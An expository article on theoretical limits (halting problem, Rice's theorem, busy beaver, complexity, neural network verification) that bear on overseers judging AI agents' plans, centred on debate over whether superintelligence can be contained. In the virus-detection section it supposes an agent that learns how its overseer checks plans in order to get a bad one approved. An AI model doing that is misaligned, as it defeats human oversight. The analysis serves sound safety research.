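# Computational and in-principle limits on predicting the consequences of complex plans

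## What does an overseer need to predict about a plan?

Results in mathematics, computer science and physics limit what anyone can work out in advance about the effects of a course of action. Some show that no general method can tell, for every computer program, what it will eventually do. Others concern how long a calculation takes, or how accurately anyone can measure the present state of the weather or a market. These results matter to artificial intelligence (AI) safety because AI systems now draw up and carry out long plans, and somebody has to decide whether to allow them. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue from computability theory that nobody could ever fully contain a machine far more intelligent than any human. They also acknowledge that engineers already verify restricted kinds of programs, for instance in train scheduling.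 How far the limits apply between these two cases is disputed.

A plan is a set of steps that an agent proposes to carry out, possibly with branches that depend on what the agent observes along the way. The overseer is the person, institution or program that decides whether the plan may start, may continue or must stop. To judge a plan before it runs, an overseer needs a world model. A world model describes how the setting responds to actions, so that someone can use it to calculate or simulate the plan's effects. World models range in size from a table of delivery times to a traffic simulator. In chess, the rules and the position determine everything that can happen on the board. But most settings in which plans matter are open worlds, which means that any model used to check the plan will leave out some of the things, people and events in them.

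### An example: a hospital changes its supplier

Suppose an AI agent proposes to move a hospital's medicine ordering to a new supplier's system in twelve steps over thirty days. The chief pharmacist is the overseer.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1. Copy the product list from the old ordering system to the new one |
| 2 | 2. Match each hospital product code to one of the new supplier's codes |
| 3 | 3. Copy stock levels and reorder points (the stock at which the system places an order) |
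| 5 | 4. Order ten low-risk products as a test |
| 9 | 5. Compare deliveries with orders; if two or more are wrong, return to step 2 |
| 10 | 6. Send instructions to ward staff and pharmacists |
| 12 | 7. Switch one ward to the new system |
| 16 | 8. Switch the other ordinary wards |
| 20 | 9. Place standing orders for refrigerated medicines |
| 23 | 10. Switch intensive care and the operating theatres |
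| 27 | 11. Cancel the standing orders with the old supplier |
| 30 | 12. Shut down the old system |

The code determines some of the effects: which records the system copies, which product codes it pairs, and the stock level at which it sends an order. The pharmacist's technicians can learn these effects by running the software on a copy of the data.

Other effects depend on suppliers and staff. Deliveries may take two days or six, the supplier may send a different pack size, and nurses on the night shift may keep telephoning the pharmacy. Past records help somewhat in predicting these effects, though less for a supplier the hospital has never used.

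The plan also has effects that nobody has modelled. Staff on a ward might hear of the change and start hoarding. The old supplier, having lost the account, might drop a delivery route that also served a nearby nursing home. Perhaps the old system prints an allergy label that everyone assumes comes from somewhere else. Nobody can list all such effects, which is why the hospital counts as an open world.

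### Four meanings of "predicting the consequences"

The pharmacist might want any of four things when she asks what the plan will do.

The overseer might want to predict the exact course of events, including which ward orders which drug at what hour, which lorry arrives late, and what is on each shelf on each of the thirty days. She might want the probability of an outcome, such as a 3% chance that at least one ward runs out of a drug. She might want a bound, such as "no ward will run out of this drug". Or she might want to rank two plans, for example by asking whether the proposal is riskier than the same plan with the old supplier kept on until day 45.

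Setting a bound on a plan's outcome can be much easier than predicting exactly what will happen. Suppose intensive care holds 200 vials of a sedative when it reorders, never uses more than 40 a day, and never waits more than four days for a delivery. At least 200 − 4 × 40 = 40 vials remain when the delivery arrives. This is true for every pattern of use within those limits, so no one has to predict which pattern will occur. But the bound depends on the limits being right. If a delivery takes six days, the ward could need 240 vials and run out.

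Predicting the exact course of events under each plan is the most demanding kind of prediction, because it would also answer the other three questions. Answering one of those three does not necessarily answer the others. The pharmacist may know that two plans both satisfy a bound without knowing which is better, and the better plan may still be unsafe. However, a ranking can be correct even when the estimated probabilities are wrong. If the pharmacist underestimates delivery times by two days for both versions of the plan, both shortage estimates will probably be too low, but the version that keeps the old supplier longer may still correctly rank first.

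Which of these she needs depends on the decision she is making. To approve the plan, she needs a bound on the outcomes she cannot accept or, if nobody can supply one, an acceptably low probability of those outcomes. The bound or probability must also cover the period after day 30, because shutting down the old system has effects beyond then.

An overseer needs to predict less to refuse a plan than to approve it. She may need only one credible course of events in which intensive care capacity runs out, or she may refuse because nobody has produced a bound. But refusal also has consequences, so if the old system is failing, she has to judge whether the plan is better or worse than doing nothing.

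An overseer who wants to change the plan needs to predict whether the amended version would turn out better than the original. To monitor the plan, she needs to look only far enough ahead to tell whether anything irreversible could happen before she would notice and stop it, and this check has to be repeated at every step. On day 12, a mistake affects one ward, and the pharmacist can still phone the old supplier. The cancellation on day 27 removes that fallback, so she needs to look further ahead before approving that step.

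An overseer can make any of the four decisions without predicting the exact course of events. Formal models of oversight can leave out some of these decisions. In the model that Alfonseca and colleagues use, a procedure called Harm takes a program and its input and returns whether running the program will harm humans. A second procedure, Control, disables the program if it will and allows it otherwise. The model covers approval and refusal and requires an exact answer for every program, but it has no step for amending a program or stopping it halfway.

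### Turing machines and the halting problem

Proving that no program can do a certain job requires a definition that covers all programs. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, gave one to show that the Entscheidungsproblem has no solution. This problem, posed by the mathematician David Hilbert, was to find a general procedure for deciding whether any given statement of formal logic can be derived.

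A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and it scans one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. *Turing Machines*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two states. In the first state, the machine writes 0, moves right and enters the second. In the second, it writes 1, moves right and returns to the first. On a blank tape, it writes alternating 0s and 1s forever.

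A Turing machine is deliberately given an endless tape and unlimited time. Most computer scientists accept that it can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can compute (the Church–Turing thesis), so a job that is beyond every Turing machine is beyond every real computer. A job that a Turing machine can do may still be beyond every real computer, because it may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Turing also described a universal machine, which takes the description of any other machine as its input and imitates it. Programs are therefore data that other programs can examine, and an automated overseer depends on this.

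The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. A program that counts down from ten and then ends will stop. A program that resends an order until it receives confirmation from the supplier's server stops only if that confirmation comes. Running a program can show that it stops but can't show that it never will, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. The behavior of even a short program can be hard to predict. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) describes one that prints another digit each time it finds another pair of twin primes (primes two apart, such as 11 and 13). Whether it will keep printing digits forever is an open question in number theory.

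No single program answers the halting question correctly in all cases. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey heard a proof from Turing in a railway carriage in 1953 and promptly forgot it. In a letter to *The Computer Journal*, Strachey (1965) set down a version that takes a few lines:

1. Suppose that someone has written a program T which examines any program R and always returns "true" if R stops and "false" if it does not.
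2. Write a new program P that contains T and applies it to P itself. If T returns "true", P enters an endless loop. If T returns "false", P stops.
3. Run P. If T returned "true", P never stops and T was wrong. If T returned "false", P stops and T was wrong again.
4. T therefore gives a wrong answer about P, which contradicts the assumption, so no such T exists.

P can examine itself because a program can process the text of any program, including its own. The argument assumes that T always returns an answer and that it must be right about P. If T may return "don't know", or has to be right only about programs too simple to contain T, the contradiction disappears.

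Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor this proof, although textbooks usually credit him with the result, and that his machines were meant to run forever. They find the self-referential argument in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing did prove that no procedure can decide, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. This problem and the halting problem can each easily be translated into the other, so Hamkins and Nenu consider it fair to give Turing qualified credit. The printing problem is arguably more natural for an overseer, since the question "Will this program ever send the command that cancels the old supplier?" has the same form.

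### Undecidable, intractable and the worst case

A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no algorithm always stops with the right answer to every question in the class. The term does not apply to a single question. Any given program either stops or does not, so a trivial program that always prints "it stops", or one that always prints "it does not", is right about it, but no single program can be right about all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues include the same caution in their definition, noting that halting can be predicted for some programs, though not for every program.

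Once mathematicians know that one problem is undecidable, they can prove that others are too by reduction. They translate every halting question into a question of the new kind, so that a method for answering the new questions would also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem uses this approach to show that every non-trivial question about what programs compute is undecidable.

An intractable problem is solvable in principle, but researchers believe that the time it needs grows too fast with the size of the problem in the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares finding whether two whole numbers share a factor with finding the factors of a single number. Euclid's method of repeated division solves the first problem in at most about five steps per decimal digit, or some 2,000 steps for 400-digit numbers. Factoring one such number by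 trying every possible divisor takes more steps than any computer could ever perform. Faster methods exist, but according to the entry, some numbers of about that size are very probably still out of reach of all present equipment. Factoring is still decidable, and nobody has proved that it has no fast method.

Much everyday surprise at computers is of this second kind. In a 1950 passage that Alfonseca and colleagues quote at the start of their paper, Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect.

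The worst-case time of an algorithm, for inputs of size n, is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that size, so a single hard input can make it enormous. A standard example of a problem with this difficulty is satisfiability, which involves setting yes-or-no variables so that a list of conditions all hold. The hospital faces this problem when it decides which wards to switch in which week, given that its one trainer cannot be in two places at once. Sixty yes-or-no choices allow 2<sup>60</sup> combinations, and checking one each second would take longer than the present age of the universe. The worst-case time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of variables. Yet the computer scientist Vardi reports that modern solvers routinely handle industrial cases with millions of variables.

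Worst cases may matter as well as typical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* states that worst-case figures are often a more reliable guide to difficulty than averages, unless fairly specific assumptions hold. An average depends on which cases turn up and how often, and an overseer who receives plans from a capable agent cannot assume that they resemble the industrial problems on which solvers do well.

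Finding a solution can also be much harder than checking it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw, which may take a long search to assemble but only a look to check. Similarly, an agent might search for days for a workable timetable of ward switches. The pharmacist's software could then check the timetable against the hospital's rules in moments, but only against the rules that somebody has written down.

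### Sound and complete checks

A check is sound if it never approves an unsafe plan, and complete if it never refuses a safe one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a check that refuses everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. If "safe" means "certain to stop", the halting proof shows that no check can always answer and be both sound and complete for all programs.

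Useful checks give up part of one property. For example, a check might approve a program only if every loop has a fixed limit on its repetitions and no part calls itself. Everything it approves will stop, so the check is sound. But it rejects the instruction "resend the order until the server confirms it", even if the server would have confirmed on the second attempt. The agent can then rewrite the step as "resend at most fifty times, then alert a pharmacist", which the check approves and which serves the hospital almost as well.

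Smaragdakis (2016) warns that specialists use "sound" in opposite senses. It typically means catching all bugs when the analysis is of a program's text, and reporting only real bugs when the analysis is of a running program. He adds that analyses which are sound for a simplified programming language are typically not sound for the full language. Similarly, a check on a plan can be sound for a simplified model of the world but not for the world itself. A check that approves the sedative order because 200 − 4 × 40 is above zero is sound if deliveries never take more than four days. If one takes six, the check has approved an unsafe plan even though its arithmetic is correct.

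### Five obstacles of different kinds

Five obstacles can prevent an overseer from making the prediction she wants. Undecidability means that no algorithm answers certain questions correctly for every program. Hardness means that an algorithm exists but may take too long on large or difficult cases. A process is computationally irreducible if no calculation much shorter than the process itself can find its outcome. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. Finally, the overseer may not know enough about the world, so her model of it omits something that matters or gets it wrong.

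These limits have different remedies, and people who confuse them tend to look for the wrong one. Undecidability concerns all possible programs, with unlimited memory and time, so a faster computer doesn't help, but restricting the programs an agent may submit can remove the problem. Hardness and irreducibility concern time, so faster machines can help with both, up to a point. Chaos concerns measurement, and would remain a problem even with an infinitely fast computer if the instruments were slightly imperfect. An overseer who lacks knowledge may be able to get it by asking, for example, how a hospital's night shift orders drugs.

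The confusion also leads to bad arguments in both directions. The undecidability of the halting problem does not imply that the pharmacist cannot know whether a ward will run out of a drug, because she has to judge one plan of twelve steps, not every possible program. If she cannot tell, it is more likely because nobody knows how long the new supplier takes to deliver refrigerated medicines. Similarly, a proof that the ordering software always stops and sends every order correctly does not establish that the wards will have their drugs, because the delivery may still be late.

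## What do Rice's theorem and the containment proof show?

The halting proof concerns only whether a program stops. An overseer usually has a different question, such as whether an ordering program will ever return an order of zero. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the same limit applies to almost all questions about what a program computes. Alfonseca and colleagues later applied similar reasoning to programs that harm people, to argue that a superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) cannot be contained. The mathematics is sound in both cases, and the dispute is about how much of an overseer's work it covers.

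### Rice's theorem

For each input, a program either returns an output or runs forever. The function it computes is defined by which inputs lead to which outputs and which lead to none. Two programs can compute the same function in different ways. For example, one might sort a list quickly and the other slowly.

A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on this function. Returning 0 for at least one input is a semantic property, while containing the word *cancel*, which a text search can check, is not. A semantic property is trivial if every program has it or no program has it. Rice's theorem is that for every non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can take the text of any program and always stop with a correct answer about whether the program has the property. Rice wrote about the sets of numbers that programs list, but textbooks usually state the theorem for functions,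 as here.

The usual proof turns an algorithm for any such property into an algorithm for the halting problem:

1. Suppose that an algorithm D decides some non-trivial semantic property. Let N be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that N lacks the property. (If N has it, use the opposite property, which D decides equally well with its answers reversed.)
2. Because the property is non-trivial, some program B has it.
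3. Take any program A and any input i. Write a new program T which, on receiving an input j, first runs A on i, throws away the result, then runs B on j and returns B's output.
4. If A stops on i, T computes the same function as B, so T has the property. If A never stops on i, T never returns anything. It then computes the same function as N and lacks the property.
5. D's answer about T therefore reveals whether A stops on i. Since A and i could be anything, D would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

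Nobody has to run T for this to work. It is enough to write T down and give the text to D.

Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", so he did not think he had shown that programs are unknowable. But he also showed that the difficulty remains even when every program is certain to stop. Suppose the hospital's software turns any stock level into an order and always finishes. The pharmacist can find out what it does at a stock level of 200 by running it. She can't test all of the infinitely many whole numbers, though, and no general method can determine, for every program of this sort, whether it ever returns 0. If she only cares about levels up to 10,000, she can try them all.

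### The containment proof

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as a programmable machine that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to R's output. They assume a precise definition of harm. Harm(R, D) is TRUE if running R on D will harm humans, and Control(R, D) acts on that answer.

The proof depends on a two-line program called HaltHarm. Given a Turing machine T and an input I, HaltHarm first runs T on I. It then executes HarmHumans(), an instruction that harms humans and takes a finite time. Theorem 1, that the harming problem is undecidable, follows in four steps:

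1. Suppose that Harm exists and is right about every program and every input.
2. Choose any T and I, and ask Harm about the program HaltHarm with the input (T, I).
3. Running T on I cannot hurt anyone, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if it reaches its second line, and it reaches its second line only if T stops.
4. Harm's answer would thus reveal whether T stops on I, for every T and I. No program can do that, so Harm does not exist.

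The proof would work with any instruction in the second line, so it has very little to do with harm. *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), an online essay, makes the same argument about a language model that must never advocate violence. The imagined model simulates a Turing machine, prints a peaceful sentence for each step, and prints a violent one if the machine stops. Anyone who could always tell whether such a model would ever advocate violence could solve the halting problem.

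The proof also doesn't show how hard the world is to predict. All the harm in it comes from one clearly labelled instruction, and the only uncertainty is whether the program will reach that instruction. If HarmHumans() is the only harmful instruction in the language and a program contains neither it nor any means of producing it, a checker can clear the program without simulating it. Alfonseca and colleagues' claim that any solution to the harming problem must simulate the program in isolation is therefore not true of every case, but Theorem 1 does not rely on that claim.

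Later in the paper, Alfonseca and colleagues derive the same conclusion from Rice's theorem, but they describe the theorem too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that "has five states" is a non-trivial property that can be checked by counting. Fox argues that containment may also depend on how a program works, not only on its outputs. For example, one machine might write a secret on its tape and erase it before giving the same harmless answer as a machine that never wrote it. Someone watching the tape could read the secret, so only the second machine is contained. Both machines compute the same function, so Rice's theorem does not apply to a property that distinguishes them.

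Fox is right about this step, but his objection does not affect Theorem 1. The HaltHarm argument derives the undecidability of harm directly from the halting problem, without using Rice's theorem, and it works equally well for harm that a program does while running. Fox himself proves that some properties outside the scope of Rice's theorem are also undecidable, and he suspects that containment is one of them.

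### A control that may refuse

Control must allow a program if and only if it is harmless. In the terms of the previous section, it must be sound and complete, and it must always return an answer. The same paper's definition of "containable" is looser. It requires a strategy that stops the machine "when there is a reason to predict" harm, and an overseer can have a reason to predict harm without being certain.

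A control that refuses every program whose text contains HarmHumans(), or could produce it, will refuse HaltHarm for every T and I. Some of those refusals are mistakes, because HaltHarm is harmless if T never stops. But these wrongly refused programs calculate forever and would harm people if they ever finished, so no overseer would want to run them.

Theorem 1 implies that any such control must refuse infinitely many harmless programs. If it wrongly refused only a hundred, a programmer could add those hundred to a list of exceptions, and the result would be the perfect control that the theorem rules out. But the theorem doesn't imply that any of the refused programs are useful, which depends on the setting. The hospital's ordering system has no instruction labelled HarmHumans(), and the command that orders a sedative can save patients or leave them without the drug they need. A control that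 refused every program containing that command would refuse the whole plan. How many useful programs a cautious check refuses therefore depends, in practice, on how well it can separate good uses of a command from bad ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues later accepted part of this. In the 2016 preprint, they stated that the containment problem is incomputable (Corollary 3) and followed this directly with an illustration. In the 2021 version, they added that people deal with other incomputable problems by approximation, and that the best case for containment is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They also changed the abstract to describe "total containment", rather than containment, as impossible in principle.

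This is a large concession, since the pharmacist routinely approves plans with a small chance of failure. It may still not go far enough, because the theorem is compatible with a cautious control that never approves a harmful program and errs only by refusing harmless ones.

### What happened to virus detection

Fred Cohen proved a similar theorem in computer security. He introduced the term "virus" to computing, using it for a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a version of itself. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) supposed that a procedure D could recognise every virus from its text. He then described a program that applies D to itself. If D classifies the program as not a virus, the program infects other programs. If D classifies it as a virus, the program infects nothing. D is wrong either way, for the same reason that Strachey's T was wrong about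 P.

Evans's 2017 essay *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* gives a version that looks much more like HaltHarm. His program runs an arbitrary program and then infects a file. Evans notices that the arbitrary program might itself be a virus that never stops. The detector would then correctly answer "virus", but that answer wouldn't tell us whether the program halts. He closes this gap by making the arbitrary program write to a temporary copy of the files, which the system destroys afterwards. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid the same problem by assuming that T is isolated from the world.

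Cohen thought imperfect defences could still be useful. He wrote that "any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme", and gave the example of a virus whose first line is always 1234567. A computer can refuse to run any program that begins with that line. The attacker can then change the line to 123456, and the defender needs a new scheme. Cohen suggested accepting a detector that flags some innocent programs and misses some viruses but catches many others.

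His later journal article, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), described defence against viruses as infeasible "in large classes of systems". Around that time he asked the US National Science Foundation to fund research on countermeasures. The foundation told him the subject was not of current interest, according to *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure* (Lemos, 2003).

Virus detectors became ordinary products even though no update can make them perfect, because any detector that always answers is wrong about infinitely many programs. Evans describes how vendors balance false alarms, which annoy customers, against missed viruses, and people still use computers. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar observation about smartphones, which people use every day although nobody has proved that a smartphone can't set off a chain of events that launches missiles.

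They doubt that this kind of practical safety would carry over to a superintelligence, and the history of viruses partly supports this doubt. When a detector misses a virus, the damage is usually limited, and the vendor can add the virus to the next update. An overseer who wrongly approves an irreversible plan may not be able to correct the mistake. Cohen's example also has an attacker who knows what the detector looks for. An agent that knew how its overseer checked plans, and wanted a bad one approved, would be in the same position.

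### Does a superintelligence have to be able to run any program?

Theorem 1 covers all programs, but superintelligent machines might form a smaller group that is easier to analyze. Alfonseca and colleagues close this gap with Assumption 2. It states that R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every input such a machine could run, and that R's language contains at least one explicit operation that harms humans. Corollary 3 depends on this assumption.

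Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by arguing that a superintelligence would be of little use otherwise. They expect such a machine to have powerful sensors, take the state of the world as its input, and use a programming language in which anyone can write any program. These features seem unavoidable to them if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They consider the methods engineers use to verify restricted programs unusable on problems of that size.

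The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* in February 2021, after press reports had presented the original paper as proof that safe AI is impossible. The response accepts the mathematics but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is entirely predictable. Engineers can also write a program so that it is easier to check.

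One of the reply's co-authors put the objection more bluntly in an online discussion, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*. He wrote that this type of reasoning "proves too much", since it would imply that nobody can show anything about any program. This is a fair criticism of the press reports, but a less fair one of the paper, which states that people can predict whether some programs halt.

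Assumption 2 also answers CSER better than it may seem to. Suppose R is one particular program, fully documented, and part of its job is to run any program it finds in its input. The overseer has only one R to study, but the questions of whether R will cause harm on a given input include every question about HaltHarm, and no algorithm answers all of them. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code is close to being such a program, so it is not enough for the overseer to know exactly which program she has.

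CSER responds that developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a sensible machine would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help. CSER compares the AI to a person with pencil and paper. Turing observed that such a person can carry out any program, but nobody regards people as unpredictable in principle for that reason.

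Another problem with Assumption 2 is that a machine can be able to run every program without being able to do harm. For example, R could run any program it receives inside a sealed workspace, write the result to a file, and never execute HarmHumans(), whatever the result. This R is universal, and the correct answer to Harm(R, D) is FALSE for every D. Corollary 3 therefore holds for the class of machines that Assumption 2 describes as a whole, but it does not follow that every machine in the class is impossible to check. That depends on whether the results of an arbitrary calculation can trigger a harmful act.

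In a similar real case, which CSER mentions, researchers proved that an operating system was correctly implemented, even though its job is to run whatever programs its users install. The proof covers only the operating system's own behavior, so an installed program can still be a bad one.

Restricted programs can also be useful because only the plan has to be restricted, not the program that finds it. Finding a good vaccination schedule for a country may take an open-ended search by a program that nobody fully understands, but the schedule itself is a finite list of deliveries and appointments, which the overseer can examine without being able to predict the search. In step 2 of the hospital's plan, the agent has to match old product codes to new ones. It could submit either a program that does the matching or the finished table of pairs. The table is much easier to check and serves the hospital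 just as well.

This does not work for every plan. Some tasks require the agent to react to events that nobody could list beforehand, and a plan with a step such as "write and run whatever code the situation requires" is as unrestricted as the agent. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that the general theorem applies there, at least if the code can reach something harmful. But they give no evidence that most valuable plans are like this, and CSER gives no evidence that few are. CSER grants that an AI system's effects may be very hard to predict in practice, and regards unintended consequences as a major potential source of risk.

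### The five-state busy beaver

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The game involves all the Turing machines with n states and two symbols that eventually stop when started on a blank tape. The busy beaver is the machine that leaves the most marks on its tape, and S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n. If one did, we could solve the halting problem for blank tapes by running any n-state machine for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop.

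When the containment paper appeared, mathematicians knew the busy beavers only for machines with fewer than five states. The best known five-state machine left 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had managed to analyze about forty others, and one of them might have beaten it. Alfonseca and colleagues reasoned that if such tiny machines are too hard to analyze, checking a superintelligence for harm must be even harder. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state figures.

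Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved both in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never reach. Removing these duplicates left 181,385,789. The team then wrote a series of programs, called deciders, that each determine whether the machines in a large family halt.

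Most of the deciders use the same idea. A configuration of a Turing machine consists of its state, its position and the contents of its tape. The decider looks for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and that contains no configuration in which the machine stops. If the decider finds such a set, the machine runs forever. If not, the machine is passed to another decider. This method is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer, which the halting proof allows.

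Every decider failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine step by step. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the entire argument, which now takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

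The paper's example no longer holds after this result, but its theorem does. Alfonseca and colleagues had already noted that the question can be decidable for any given n, although the algorithm must become more complex without limit as n grows. The result offers an overseer some encouragement, because people settled every case in a very large class of programs even though no method works for all programs. But this took them decades, for machines with at most ten rules each.

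It is already much harder to determine whether six-state machines stop. Of roughly 33 billion, about 1,214 remained unsettled when Blanchard and colleagues wrote, or about one in 27 million. One of these, which they call Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and repeats a short calculation. If the number is even, the machine multiplies it by 3/2, and if it is odd, the machine multiplies it by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. It stops only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probability estimate suggests this is extremely unlikely, but nobody has proved that it never happens.

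CSER states that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". Nobody designed Antihydra, which turned up in a systematic search. Someone may yet prove how it behaves, so Antihydra does not refute the claim, but it shows that very hard cases can arise by accident, even if they are rare.

People can deliberately build programs that are even harder to predict. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no proof from those axioms can establish this. The limit therefore applies even to a particular program with a complete and fairly short description, not only to arbitrary programs. An overseer who found this machine in a plan, with a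 harmful command set to run if it stopped, could still refuse the plan.

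## Does undecidability apply to real computers and AI systems?

The proofs about halting and harm concern machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with fixed memory and no outside input has a finite number of possible states, where a state is the entire contents of its memory. Each state determines the next, so a computer that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same steps forever. An overseer can find out whether it ever stops by running it for as many steps as it has possible states. If it is still running after that, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. She can use the same method to find out whether it will ever send a particular order. All such questions about a real computer with no outside input are therefore decidable.

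### How much finite memory helps

One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, so a memory of that size has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>2466</sup>. A computer running a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10<sup>36</sup> steps. Finite memory therefore makes the question decidable, but answering it by this method is still intractable.

A computer with a little over two kilobytes of memory can check one with a single kilobyte. It needs only a copy of the other machine's memory and a counter that can reach 2<sup>8192</sup>, which takes up about a kilobyte. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the memory required when they say, in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, that checking any computer takes a much larger one, so some computer will always remain unchecked. The real obstacle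 is time. They suggest that designers aim for something like 2<sup>80</sup> possibilities to check, rather than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, but even 2<sup>80</sup> would take a million computers 38 years if each checked a billion states a second.

But these figures describe the slowest method, and a program with a large number of states can still be easy to predict. A program that counts down from a number a kilobyte long may pass through nearly all of those 10<sup>2466</sup> states, yet anyone who reads it can see that it will stop. Finite memory changes little for the overseer. It gives her one method that works for every program, but that method takes too long to use, so she still depends on faster methods that work only for some.

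### Which AI systems are finite?

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, claim that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behavior. Whether the claim applies to a given product depends largely on how much memory the product can use.

A language model is a neural network that processes text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Most are transformers, which can process only a limited number of tokens at once. This limit is called the context window. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 1,000 tokens has 10<sup>5000</sup> possible inputs. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and then stops, so it is a finite system, though it has far too many inputs to check one by one.

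Many papers nevertheless claim that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can compute anything a Turing machine can. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of the proofs let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the input. This amounts to using a bigger model for each longer input, which nobody does in practice. For example, Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, prove that a transformer with fixed precision has the same power as a Turing machine whose memory is about as long as the transformer's context window. This result is compatible with the objection, because a fixed window corresponds to a fixed amount of memory.

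What a complete system can compute also depends on how it handles text that no longer fits in the context window. Cui and colleagues compare several ways of handling this text, partly using earlier results.

| Treatment of text that does not fit | Memory | What the system can compute |
|---|---|---|
| The model replaces older text with a summary | Fixed | Only what a machine with finitely many states can. It cannot check sums of numbers of any length, for instance |
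| The model reads from the front of a queue and adds each new token at the back | Grows in proportion to the input | What a Turing machine with that much tape can |
| The system reads and writes external memory, or runs programs in a general language | No fixed limit | Whatever a Turing machine can |

Coding agents such as Claude Code summarize older text, as in the first row, but they also write files and run programs, so they belong in the last row. Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever model it contains. Although its disk is finite, an agent that can rent more storage has no fixed number of states, and even a fixed number would be too large to be useful. The unbounded model is therefore a reasonable description of such an agent, although a single call to a language model is a finite calculation.

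Melo and colleagues describe how a model that always stops can become part of a system that might not. A single call to the model always ends because developers cap the number of tokens. But if a program keeps calling the model until its output marks the task as finished, nothing guarantees that the program will stop. Some developers also suppress the token that ends a model's reasoning and insert the word "Wait" to prolong the reasoning. A loop makes the system undecidable only if its memory can also grow without limit. The warning is still useful in practice, because the pharmacist could have a guarantee that every call will end and still not know whether the agent will ever finish moving the hospital to its new supplier.

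### Verifying a neural network

For a network of fixed size, the relevant limit is hardness. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) states this about deployed language models and cites a 2017 result by Katz, Barrett and colleagues that checking simple properties of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) is NP-complete. A ReLU adds up its inputs, multiplied by fixed weights, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Finding an input that violates the property is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as the satisfiability problem, though confirming that a given input violates it is quick.

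The problem is hard because each unit can be either on (passing on a positive sum) or off. If we know which units are on, the whole network is a linear formula, and checking its largest possible output is easy. But 60 units have up to 2<sup>60</sup> combinations of on and off.

Verifiers avoid trying most of the combinations by calculating bounds. For example, a network might have two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One unit calculates x − y, another calculates y − x, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. Each unit passes on at most 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but looser than necessary, because the two units can never be on together. If the verifier splits the problem by whether the first unit is on or off, the output is at most 1 in both cases. Modern verifiers repeat this, splitting only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question. In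 the worst case, they still have to split exponentially many times.

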